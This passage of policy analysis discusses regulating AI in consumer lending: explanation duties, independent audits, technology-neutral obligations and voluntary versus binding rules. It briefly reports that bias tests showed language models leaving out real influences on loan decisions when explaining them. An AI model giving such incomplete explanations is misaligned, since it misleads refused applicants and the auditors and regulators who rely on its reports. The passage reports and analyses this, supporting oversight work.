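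The demand for explanations partly repeats US law, which already requires lenders to give reasons for a rejection. Ensuring that those reasons are true is harder, because language models can leave out influences on a loan decision when they explain it, as the tests of bias showed. A bank could therefore send every applicant a clear but wrong explanation. Independent audits would address this more directly, because an auditor could change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changed. However, a small bank with one purchased model might pay nearly as much for an audit as a large bank. Regulators could reduce the cost by letting banks that use the same model share an audit, with a separate check of each bank's data.

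The two sides disagree less if one separates rules about methods from rules about results. A rule that prescribed a particular drift measure or a minimum number of reviewers would become outdated and might force banks to do useless work. Rules could instead require banks to name one accountable person, keep decision records, give applicants the real reasons for decisions and be able to stop the system. These duties would not depend on the technology, so a bank could meet them with logistic regression or with an agent released next year.

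Voluntary guidance, the US approach, is least likely to work where a bank loses little from its mistakes. Banks already have reason to stop an agent that sends their money to the wrong accounts, and examiners can press them if the risk is large. Banks have much less reason to look for creditworthy applicants they have refused. The case for binding duties is therefore strongest in consumer lending, where the EU and Massachusetts have used them.
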